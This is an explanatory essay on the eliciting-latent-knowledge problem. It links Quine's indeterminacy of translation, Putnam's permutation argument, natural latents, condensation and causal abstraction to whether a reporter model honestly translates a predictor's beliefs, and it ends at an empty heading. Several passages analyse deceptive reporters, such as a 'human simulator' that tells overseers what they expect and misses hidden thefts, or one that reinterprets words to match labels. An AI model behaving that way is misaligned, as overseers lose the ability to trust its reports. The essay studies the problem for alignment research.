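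Training can at least accept more than one wording. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising it only if it is unambiguously worse. Neither "Probably not" nor the longer answer about the cat would then be penalised. Probabilities are harder to handle this way. If the diamond stays safe, a reporter that gave that outcome a 10% chance has not clearly made a mistake, because unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues would instead sample many possible outcomes from the predictor's beliefs, have the reporter answer questions about each one, and estimate probabilities from the answers.

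A true answer can still mislead by leaving something out. For example, "The camera shows a diamond" can be true while the diamond is being stolen. People could check the facts behind a longer answer by asking narrow questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", perhaps with AI assistants arguing over what the answer omits. Deciding which omissions matter would still require judgements about what people value, but people could no longer mistake a false answer to a narrow question for a difference in emphasis.

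A more ambitious reply is that safety may not require answers to open or borderline questions. Christiano and colleagues argue that as long as things are going well, people are obviously alive and healthy. If that becomes a borderline question, something has already gone wrong, and the AI doesn't need to answer it correctly to be useful. People could leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Each person would judge only whether the next day or so went well and whom to trust with the next decision, and the person they trust would then do the same.

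This chain of decisions has the same structure as the case of the diamond's atoms. Each day's change may look harmless, but thousands of them can lead to an outcome the first person would have rejected. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and point out that people already take it whenever their choices affect who they become. It also seems that a borderline case can arise without anything having gone wrong. A patient might choose to have implants replace failing neurons a few at a time. Eventually it could become unclear whether the patient's original mind was still there, even though the treatment was working as the patient had hoped. A system that treated every borderline case as a warning would advise against this treatment.

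## Indeterminate translation in the philosophy of language

Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that translation has no single right answer, even for a word as ordinary as "rabbit". He held that two people could write manuals for translating the same language that both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet contradict each other. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

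### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagines a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and has no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. The linguist also has to guess the words for yes and no. If the speaker always answers "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks and see which answer follows, because that word probably means yes.

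The evidence amounts to what Quine calls stimulus meaning. A stimulation is whatever reaches the speaker's senses over a short period, such as a changing pattern of light on the eyes. A sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation counts as prompting assent only if the speaker would dissent after some other stimulation, then assent when given this one and asked again. The negative stimulus meaning is the same with assent and dissent swapped, and the two sets together are the stimulus meaning. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist has translated the sentence.

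Quine defined stimulus meaning in terms of stimulations instead of rabbits because a good counterfeit rabbit produces the same stimulation as a real one. Stimulus meaning depends only on how things look, so it has the same limit as the camera in the vault.

Translating the sentence does not settle what the word refers to. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these:

- rabbits
- rabbit stages, meaning brief slices of a rabbit's life
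- undetached rabbit parts
- the single scattered object that all rabbits make up together
- rabbithood, the property that all rabbits share

Pointing can't show a linguist whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" (a brief segment of a rabbit's life), because anyone who points at one also points at the other. The linguist could instead point at a rabbit twice, a minute apart, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but this requires translating "is the same as". Suppose the speaker says yes to a question that uses some local phrase for the comparison. If the phrase means "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits, because stages a minute apart are different stages. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", gavagais are stages. The speaker's answers fit both translations. Quine called such guesses about words and constructions analytical hypotheses, and thought linguists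 could always offset a change in one by changing others.

Quine claimed more than that translation is difficult. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he thought there was no fact about what "gavagai" refers to for the linguist to discover. Linguists prefer to translate short words as names for whole animals, but Quine regarded this as a practical habit that reveals nothing about the language. Bilingual speakers don't settle the matter either. One may have a particular way of matching the two languages built into their nervous system, but another could match them differently and speak both just as well.

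Quine did not produce two complete rival translation manuals. Writing the second would mean translating a whole language again, and he thought it was enough to consider what evidence a translator could have. Nick Bostrom's *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees, and that the degree is probably not very high.

### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

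The philosopher Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that "rabbit" has to combine with other words, which narrows the choice. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out his argument. Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. We then have to decide what "white" applies to:

- If it applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a white rabbit, because the foot is both white and a rabbit part.
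- If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" works but "white house" doesn't.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, houses work, but the foot is a white thing too, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

Jerry Fodor added a similar problem. A rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear. If "rabbit" and "ear" refer to undetached parts of those things, then "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" seems to be true.

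Williams tries to defend Quine by working out the rival readings in detail. For the rabbit-stage reading, he adds a relation that links stages of the same rabbit. "A rabbit was running and is now sitting" is then true if a sitting stage is linked to an earlier running one. A hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday contains infinitely many stages, but the count is still one if linked stages are treated as the same rabbit. For the rabbit-part reading, he adds a similar relation between parts of the same rabbit and makes the truth of a sentence depend on a place as well as a time.

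So the rival translations remain possible, at least for the fragment of English that Williams covers, but they need extra machinery. Translating with whole rabbits requires neither relation, with stages one, and with parts both. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should be as simple as possible, which would favour whole rabbits. Quine could reply that simplicity is another preference of translators. Favouring simplicity can also cause problems when training a reporter, because a penalty on description length can select the human simulator.

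### Solving for belief and meaning together

Quine's student Donald Davidson broadened the task from translation to radical interpretation, which means working out what a speaker means and believes with no prior knowledge of either. This is difficult because the interpreter needs to know one to work out the other. If someone calls a hare "gavagai", the word may cover hares, or it may mean "rabbit" and the speaker may have mistaken the hare for one.

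Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, then looks for meanings that make the speaker's sentences mostly true. He accepted that more than one interpretation might pass this test. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that interpretation does not require charity, and that an interpreter should begin with what the speaker perceives and then work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings.

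Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed a larger problem. Imagine knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside him and his entire history. The task is to work out his beliefs and desires in our language, the same beliefs and desires in his language, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis proposed six constraints:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his circumstances.
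- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** He and the people he talks to generally try to speak the truth, and expect it of one another.
- **Generativity.** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation.** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle.** He has the same beliefs and desires whichever language we state them in.

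Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to start with all of Karl's behaviour and all the evidence Karl has received, and to treat speech as just more behaviour. If Karl takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, we can infer that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. We work out only afterwards which of his sentences means "It's going to rain".

Lewis conceded that some indeterminacy would remain. The truth conditions of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of the words in them, which is Quine's point about "gavagai". The constraints may also conflict, so that several compromises are equally good. But he refused to accept that two solutions could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or when his sentences are true. If someone proved that this could happen, he would conclude that we had overlooked a constraint. He presented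 this as a conviction, without arguing for it.

### Any structure fits enough objects

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related difficulty decades earlier, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if you can pair their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, a group of acquaintances has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other.

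Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that we learn almost nothing about a collection from knowing only that some relation gives it a certain structure. Suppose four people form a ring, in which each knows two of the others. A teapot, the moon, a shoe and Belgium also form a ring if we define a relation that holds between the teapot and the moon, the moon and the shoe, the shoe and Belgium, and Belgium and the teapot, and between no other pairs. We could do the same with any four things, so knowing that some relation arranges a collection in this way tells us only how many things it contains. The claim becomes informative when we specify the relation, such as being acquainted.

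The same objection applies to a claim that some map matches a network's activations to human concepts. If the map is unrestricted, the claim is nearly trivial. A theorem about neural networks shows that such a map can fit any algorithm to any network.

Hilary Putnam developed a similar argument about reference in the 1970s and 1980s. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates it with five objects, but three are enough. Suppose the world contains only a diamond, a camera and a thief. The names "Gem", "Cam" and "Rob" refer to them in that order. The diamond is the only thing that sparkles, the thief is the only human, and the camera films the other two.

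To construct a rival reading, replace the diamond with the camera, the camera with the thief, and the thief with the diamond, wherever they occur:

| Word | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Gem" | The diamond | The camera |
| "Cam" | The camera | The thief |
| "Rob" | The thief | The diamond |
| "sparkles" | True of the diamond | True of the camera |
| "is human" | True of the thief | True of the diamond |
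| "films" | Holds from camera to diamond and from camera to thief | Holds from thief to camera and from thief to diamond |

Every word has changed its reference, but every sentence keeps its truth value:

| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Rival reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gem sparkles" | The diamond is what "sparkles" is true of | The camera is what "sparkles" is true of | True |
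| "Rob sparkles" | "Sparkles" is not true of the thief | "Sparkles" is not true of the diamond | False |
| "Cam films Gem" | "Films" holds from camera to diamond | "Films" holds from thief to camera | True |
| "Gem films Cam" | "Films" does not hold from diamond to camera | "Films" does not hold from camera to thief | False |
| "Something films everything else" | The camera does | The thief does | True |

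In general, words can be reinterpreted this way without changing which sentences are true. Let *π* be a rule that rearranges the objects, giving each one a replacement, possibly itself, so that no two objects have the same replacement. If a name referred to *a*, it now refers to *π*(*a*). A predicate is now true of *π*(*x*) exactly when it was true of *x*, so a sentence that applies a predicate to a name keeps its truth value. Sentences with "all" and "some" also keep their truth values, because the objects are the same ones as before. Excluding the rule that changes nothing, there are five such rules for three objects and more than 3.6 million for ten.

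Hypothetical questions don't distinguish between the rival interpretations either. Putnam showed how to let a word's reference vary between possible situations. For example, "cat" could refer to cherries in some of them, and "A cat is on a mat" would still be true in exactly the situations where it is true now.

### Causes and natural properties

One reply is that words refer to things through causes. "Neptune" refers to a planet because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846, and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. A reading on which it refers to a teapot ignores this history. Putnam answered that "words refer to what they are causally connected to" is just another sentence whose words need interpreting, so adding it to our theory doesn't determine what our words refer to. Lewis later replied that the causal connection itself is the constraint, not the truth of a sentence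 about it. Lewis seems right, since a constraint can hold whether or not anybody has described it correctly.

Bas van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* identifies a similar assumption in another of Putnam's arguments, which concludes that an ideal theory must be true on some acceptable reading. In a language whose only descriptive word is "water", a theory might imply that infinitely many things are water. If there are only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false on every reading where "water" refers to water. Putnam can avoid this result only by insisting that the permitted constraints do not already fix what "water" refers to.

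Causal connections do less to settle what a word refers to in the rabbit case than in the teapot case because, as Williams points out, whatever puts a speaker in contact with a rabbit usually also puts them in contact with its stages and parts. The vault has a more serious version of this problem. Light from the diamond reaches the camera, the camera produces an image, and the image affects the predictor's activations. In ordinary cases, an activation is causally connected to both the diamond and its image, so we can't tell which one it stands for just from the existence of a causal connection.

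Lewis's other reply was that some properties, which he called natural, are better candidates for reference because they mark real similarities between things. If the world contained many diamonds and many other objects, a rival reading of "sparkles" would typically apply to things with nothing in common. The ordinary reading is much more natural, so it is the correct one if it fits the way people use the word about as well as the rival does.

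Critics question how to measure naturalness. Lewis suggested that a property is more natural the more simply we can define it from the basic properties of physics. But a definition of "rabbit" in those terms would be extremely long, so the word might turn out to refer to a simpler property that fits our use of it less well. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, objects to the underlying account of reference, in which we choose referents for all of a speaker's words together so that the speaker's overall theory is as true as possible. He argues that this commits Lewis to a harmful kind of holism, the view that the content of each part depends on the whole.

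Naturalness is a good reason to reject the rival reading of "Gem". It helps less in deciding whether a variable in a predictor stands for "diamond" or "looks like a diamond on camera", because the second property is not arbitrary either.

### Making the teacher right

Logicians call an assignment of referents to words an interpretation, and an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true is a model of those sentences. In training a reporter, the labels play the role of the sentences, the predictor's internal states are the possible referents, and the reporter contains the dictionary that connects the two. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the labels true, and the predictor can't correct a wrong one as a human speaker could.

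Putnam's rival readings would be harmless here, because they preserve the truth value of every sentence. A reporter that used one would give the same yes-or-no answers as the direct translator, including about thefts that nobody noticed. The dangerous readings make the labelled sentences true but lead to different answers about other sentences. A bigger predictor allows more of these readings, because it has more internal states that a dictionary could use.

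Some dishonest reporters also translate, in a sense. If the predictor forecasts how people will behave, it may have a variable for what the owner will believe about the diamond. A reporter could treat "The diamond is there" as a statement about this variable. It would then read the variable accurately and give the same answers as a human simulator.

Another reporter could work out the teacher's likely answer and then choose a meaning for "diamond" that makes it true. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the video, the reporter could take "diamond" to mean the pedestal, which is still there, and answer yes. Such reinterpretations are widely available, because Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic can be interpreted so that all of them are true, and logicians have methods for constructing such an interpretation. Requiring the reporter to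 use the same dictionary for every question would prevent the crudest version of this trick, but many dictionaries may still fit all the labels.

Interpreting the predictor charitably, by assuming that it shares people's beliefs as far as possible, makes this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 forecasts as showing a safe diamond, but ten of them show fakes that nobody detected. If "diamond" has its ordinary meaning, the predictor's state matches 990 labels. If it means "what looks like a diamond on camera", the state matches all 1,000. A charitable interpreter will therefore choose the second meaning, which is the same mistake the human simulator makes.

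Lewis's more careful version of charity avoids this. It credits Karl with the beliefs that we would have formed from his evidence and training, even where they differ from ours. The predictor has learned from its data that the plan corrupts the camera. Anyone who had learned this would conclude that the diamond was gone, so Lewis's version attributes that belief to the predictor. But people can apply it only if they can work out what the predictor's evidence supports, and the predictor is most useful where they can't. Lewis was asking what makes an interpretation correct, and did not offer his constraints as a practical way to find one.

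### Interpreting a network from the inside

David Chalmers describes the corresponding project for AI, which he calls computational interpretation, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It means working out a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, from the computational facts about the system and relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers notes that Lewis's version of radical interpretation can take internal mechanisms into account, as work on the insides of networks must.

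Quine's linguist could not look inside the speaker's head. Quine would not have wanted to even if it were possible, because he was studying the usage that speakers of a language share, and their nervous systems may be very different. This reason does not apply to the predictor, which has no community of speakers and whose particular wiring is what the interpreter wants to understand. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called his own statement of the problem too individualistic because Karl, the person being interpreted, belongs to a kind, but added that it would have been the right question if Karl were a unique being. A newly trained network may be much closer to that case than any person is.

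More evidence helps only if we know what to look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a representation in a language model counts as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It does not, for example, treat both a statement and its denial as true.
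- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

Experiments show the limits of relying on any one of these four standards. Together, they would exclude most scrambled dictionaries, and especially a reporter that chooses a new meaning for each answer. But a variable for what the owner believes might pass all four. It would be accurate wherever the owner is well informed, and as coherent and uniform as the owner's beliefs. The predictor would also use it to forecast what the owner does next.

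Intervening in the network could separate this variable from one for the diamond. Suppose the predictor expects a theft hidden by a faked video, after which the thief phones a dealer. Researchers find two variables that might represent the diamond. Changing the first from "gone" to "there" removes the phone call from the forecast and leaves the owner's behaviour as it was. Changing the second from "there" to "gone" makes the owner call the police, but the thief still phones the dealer. The first variable is therefore the better candidate for "diamond", even though the two might agree in every labelled case. Quine's linguist could not run this kind of test, because he could show the speaker another rabbit but could not change one of the speaker's beliefs and watch what followed. The test depends on finding variables that researchers can change separately, which is harder if the knowledge is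 spread across the network.

This answers the part of Quine's argument that depends on restricting the evidence to behaviour, but it does not refute his claim that some differences between translations correspond to no fact. The experiment would come out the same whether the first variable stood for the diamond, its current stage or its undetached parts. The variable could even stand for "every sensor except the camera will behave as if the diamond were there", because the predictor forecasts only how sensors will behave.

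None of these readings would mislead the owner about a theft like this one. Diamonds, diamond stages and undetached diamond parts leave the vault together. An owner who learned that every other sensor would behave as if the diamond were gone would also reject the plan.

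## Mathematical conditions for translating between two models

Statisticians call a latent variable non-identifiable if models that define it differently make exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which model is right. The different interpretations of the predictor's diamond variable are one example. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain test scores, has a simpler one.

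### Rotating two abilities

Suppose a psychologist explains pupils' scores on three tests by two latent abilities, verbal (*v*) and mathematical (*m*). The abilities are independent, and each has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A second psychologist prefers a general ability *g* and a leaning towards numbers over words, *h*:

*g* = 0.6*v* + 0.8*m*

*h* = −0.8*v* + 0.6*m*

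If you plot each pupil as a point with coordinates *v* and *m*, the second psychologist has turned the axes by about 53 degrees. Both can explain the scores, given here as points above or below average, with random errors left out:

| Test | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10*v* | 6*g* − 8*h* |
| Arithmetic | 10*m* | 8*g* + 6*h* |
| Word problems | 6*v* + 8*m* | 10*g* |

The new abilities are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In both models, every score has a variance of 100, and the covariance is 0 between reading and arithmetic, 60 between reading and word problems, and 80 between arithmetic and word problems. These numbers determine a normal distribution, so the two psychologists agree on every prediction, but they disagree about whether word problems draw on one ability or two. Rotating the abilities by any other angle would give another model that fits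 equally well.

A translation exists because a pupil's *g* and *h* together determine *v* and *m*. The scores alone don't determine which angle is right, but a few labels could. Someone who knew the true verbal ability of two suitable pupils could solve for the two numbers that turn *g* and *h* into *v*. But the map *c* from a predictor to human concepts might contain millions of unknown numbers, and labels are missing where they matter most.

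*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers name their factors and then treat them as real. He thought a latent variable is never more than what the model specifies and the observations contain.

More varied data can sometimes determine the angle. Suppose pupils in a second school vary more in verbal ability, with a variance of 4. In that school *g* and *h* have a covariance of −1.44, so they are no longer independent. If both psychologists require the abilities to be independent in both schools, only the first model meets this requirement, apart from changes of order or sign. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves a much more general theorem of this kind, which also covers non-linear models. If the distribution of the latents changes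 enough between known conditions, and some further assumptions hold, models that fit the same data share certain latents, up to their order and an invertible change of scale for each.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one modeller can be certain that a translation exists. Suppose an owner and a predictor give the same probabilities to every combination of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents, Λ for the owner and Λ′ for the predictor. Each latent has to account for everything the two observations have in common. The owner wants a guarantee that Λ is a function of Λ′, whichever latent the predictor happens to use. The owner has this guarantee exactly when Λ is a "natural latent", which means that it meets two conditions:

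- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, learning one observation does not change the probabilities of the other: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to recover Λ: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

By redundancy, both observations contain all the information in Λ. Λ′ accounts for everything the observations share, so it must contain that information too. No weaker condition would be enough. Suppose the predictor uses *X*₁ itself as its latent, which is allowed because once you know *X*₁, learning it again changes nothing. The owner's guarantee then requires that *X*₁ determine Λ, and the same argument applies to *X*₂.

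Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the error as entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. In their example, someone flips a coin with a fixed but unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias meets the first condition exactly, because once the bias is known, the first batch does not help predict the second.

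The question of whether most flips land heads nearly meets the second condition. A coin that lands heads 700 times in the first batch will almost certainly land mostly heads in the second. After you see one batch, your uncertainty about the majority in the other averages only 0.058 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

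Neither quantity is a perfect natural latent. Knowing the majority leaves the batches dependent, since a coin that lands heads 900 times in the first batch will probably land heads far more than 501 times in the second. The exact bias fails the second condition because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of it. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves more dependence between the batches. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a better example. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of separate regions are almost independent once the temperature is known.

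### Would the diamond qualify?

The camera can serve as one observation and the pressure plate under the diamond as the other. If nobody tampers with them, each shows whether the diamond is there, and their errors are unrelated. "The diamond is there" is then close to a natural latent, and any predictor that explains the correlation between the two readings must contain it.

Now suppose the diamond is safe 90% of the time, a thief takes it in plain view 9% of the time, and a thief takes it and fakes both readings 1% of the time. The readings always agree, and the natural latent is whether both sensors show a diamond. A predictor could explain the readings perfectly with this variable alone, without having a variable for the diamond itself.

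The approximate theorem doesn't help much. When the readings show a diamond, the diamond is missing in one case out of 91, so the owner's average uncertainty after seeing a reading is about 0.08 bits, not much more than in the coin example. By this measure the diamond nearly meets the redundancy condition. But a reporter that always trusted the sensors would be as accurate as the small error suggests and still miss every hidden theft, because an average over all cases gives little weight to the rare ones the owner built the system to catch.

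Contributors to the LessWrong discussion of *Natural latents* raise the same difficulty, which is that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine. In the diamond example, other evidence might remove this difficulty. If every theft also leads to a missing van and a phone call to a dealer, the theft may be a natural latent for those two observations. The owner doesn't have to see them for the theorem to apply, but the owner and the predictor must make the same predictions about them.

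That assumption is doubtful in the vault. In the earlier example with the corrupted camera, the owner gave a reassuring video a probability of 90.1%, while the predictor, which understood the plan, gave it 99.05%. Approximate agreement would not be enough either. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a weakness of this kind, and a participant in the same LessWrong discussion acknowledges that the theorem requires the predictions to agree exactly.

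The theorem also shows only that a translator exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that two speakers who both use natural latents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Condensation

A model with a single latent shared by every observation is very simple. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows a separate latent for every group of observations. *Elementary condensation* illustrates this with three words, which form seven possible groups. A valid representation may leave some groups empty, but the latents attached to a word must be enough to reconstruct it. "The topic is animals" is not enough, because it doesn't distinguish a cat from a dog.

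A representation scores well if you need to look up as little as possible to answer a question about any group of observations. Suppose there are two words, either both animals ("cat" or "dog") or both tools ("saw" or "drill"), with all combinations equally likely. Each word has two bits of entropy, and the pair has three because the words share a topic. Three representations give different costs:

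| What the representation stores | Bits to recover one word | Bits to recover both |
|---|---|---|
| The topic once, plus one choice for each word | 2 | 3 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 |
| Both words together in one latent | 3 | 3 |

No representation of a group of observations can use fewer bits, on average, than the entropy of those observations. A representation that reaches this minimum for every group is a perfect condensation. According to *A summary of condensation*, perfect condensation is possible only if you can recover each latent from any one of the observations it contributes to. The latents must also form a Bayes net in which the wider latents point to the narrower ones.

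If two people find perfect condensations of the same observations, any latent in one model, together with all the wider latents above it, determines the corresponding group of latents in the other model, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that any two natural latents determine each other is the special case in which one latent covers all the observations and each remaining latent belongs to a single observation.

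If a thief steals the diamond and fakes both the camera and plate readings, you can't recover the theft from either reading, so it can't be a shared latent in a perfect condensation of them. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, but its guarantee weakens as more information leaks between neighbouring latents.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat also discusses how far the theory applies to images. One latent might represent a tree's position and others its branches. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, you can work out the tree's position without seeing any particular branch. If they are nearly as large, the two kinds of latent are hard to separate. Eisenstat gives reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene, which are what a camera image records, have the nearly perfect condensations for which his strongest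 conclusions hold.

The theorem also requires both models to condense the scene well, so a suitable scene would not be enough by itself. Training a predictor only for accuracy does not directly reward this. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents where they exist, because these latents are the smallest summaries that connect separate observations. This is an informal argument about what training favours, and the theorems neither prove it nor depend on it.

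### A map that can match anything

The theorems above compare models by their predictions. Researchers can also open up a network, change one variable at a time and see what happens to the forecast, as in the test that separated "the diamond is gone" from "the owner thinks it is gone". Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm:

1. Choose a map that turns a layer's activations into new variables without losing any information.
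2. Assign some of the new variables to each intermediate step of the algorithm.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy the variables for one step from the second run into the first.
4. Turn the variables back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether its output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of correct outputs is the "interchange intervention accuracy". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, some map always scores 100%, whatever the network and the algorithm. They make five assumptions:

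- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations hold a complete record of the input, so a complicated enough map can, in effect, recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select activations that produce the right output. Newman's objection to Russell applies here too, because the existence of some map that makes a structure fit is trivial.

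Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training would find such maps. They compared three kinds: one that leaves the activations unchanged, a linear map that rotates or reflects them, and a non-linear map computed by a neural network. The first task was to decide whether two comparisons, *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *x*₃ = *x*₄, have the same answer. A three-layer network got more than 99% of these problems right. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network worked out the comparisons in its early layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network did the computation.

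The non-linear maps also scored more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights. But all three kinds of map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies *x*₁ before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small, since the network did seem to encode *x*₁.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, one variable records the order in which the names appear, and this determines the answer. Before any training, a non-linear map could match models of every size perfectly to this algorithm. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a non-linear map could still match them to the algorithm after training, though less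 well. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but these matches also occurred in models that could not.

The method clearly came from the map, because an untrained network has no method for finding Juana. A reporter poses the same danger. Christiano and colleagues describe a human simulator, a reporter whose answers may fit everything people can check even though the reporter has added the structure that people hoped to find in the predictor.

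### Limiting the map

The natural remedy is to allow only simple maps. On the language task, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress and was nearly perfect only after full training. This suggests the linear maps reflected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, which may mean they had learned part of the task too.

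They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the information they want is encoded linearly. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives conditions under which a language model would encode concepts this way. The possible next words must be varied enough, and the text so far must almost completely determine the concepts. Each set of activations is then a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. In the diamond example, the second condition is easier to meet than redundancy, because the predictor can use its whole input, including the plan, and no single sensor has to reveal the theft. But the theorem is about models that predict the next word, and a person would still have to separate the mixture into individual concepts.

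Without evidence of linear encoding, researchers must balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no accepted way to do this. A complexity limit strict enough to stop a reporter from inventing structure may also rule out an honest reporter, since a direct translator can be more complex than the human simulator.

Another safeguard is to test maps on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that has only memorised its training cases would fail this way, so the test can expose invented structure. But a human simulator would pass, because it answers correctly about any new case that people can label.

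### Translating without a dictionary

Evidence about a translation may also come from sources other than labels. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when someone could learn to translate sperm whale calls without translated examples. They assume that a correct translator exists and belongs to a known family of candidates. They also assume that a language model can estimate how plausible any English text is as a translation of whale communication. Their method chooses the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall.

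Their small example uses three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones, including "sharks eat sharks". "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, which suggests that they match. "Siarc" and "sharks" probably match too, because each is the only word in its language that appears twice in one sentence. "Eog" is then probably salmon, which leaves herring for "bennog". Putnam's rearrangement of objects would not be allowed here, because it would change who eats whom.

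Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a model with *n* things in the English network of facts and *r* in the source language. Each thing takes part in *d* English facts on average, and *α* measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With at least 99% probability, after *m* sentences the share of wrong translations is at most a constant times

log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

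More sentences shrink the second term but not the first. The first term comes from parts of the network that look alike, such as two groups of three animals with the same pattern of who eats whom. Richer knowledge makes such coincidences rarer, so a more complex language is easier to translate. In simulations with up to ten things, accuracy rose with complexity, as the theory predicts.

A second model assumes no grammatical structure. In this model, the laws of nature rule out a random share *α* of all texts as nonsense in both languages, so wrong translators can be detected when they produce nonsense. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to the translator's length in bits. If *α* is one half and the translator is 1,000 bits long, the full version of the bound implies that about 840,000 sample texts from a language with 13.4 million texts would keep the error below 1%, with 99%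 probability. A million-bit translator would need about a thousand times as many sample texts, from a language with about a thousand times as many texts. This is encouraging for the vault, because people can run the predictor as often as they like and its internal "language" may be enormous, so there may be enough text to identify even a long translator.

People would judge translations by plausibility, and the human simulator is good at producing plausible ones. The theory assumes that the nonsense is random and unrelated to the candidate translators, so any wrong translator should eventually produce some. The human simulator avoids this because it is built around what people find plausible. Both models also require different source texts to have different translations. This excludes the simplest human simulator, which describes a real scene and a perfect fake identically, but a modified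 version could meet the requirement by adding harmless details that depend on the predictor's state.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge the related puzzle that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Their bounds leave out the computing time needed to find the best translator, which could be prohibitive.

### When both models share their variables

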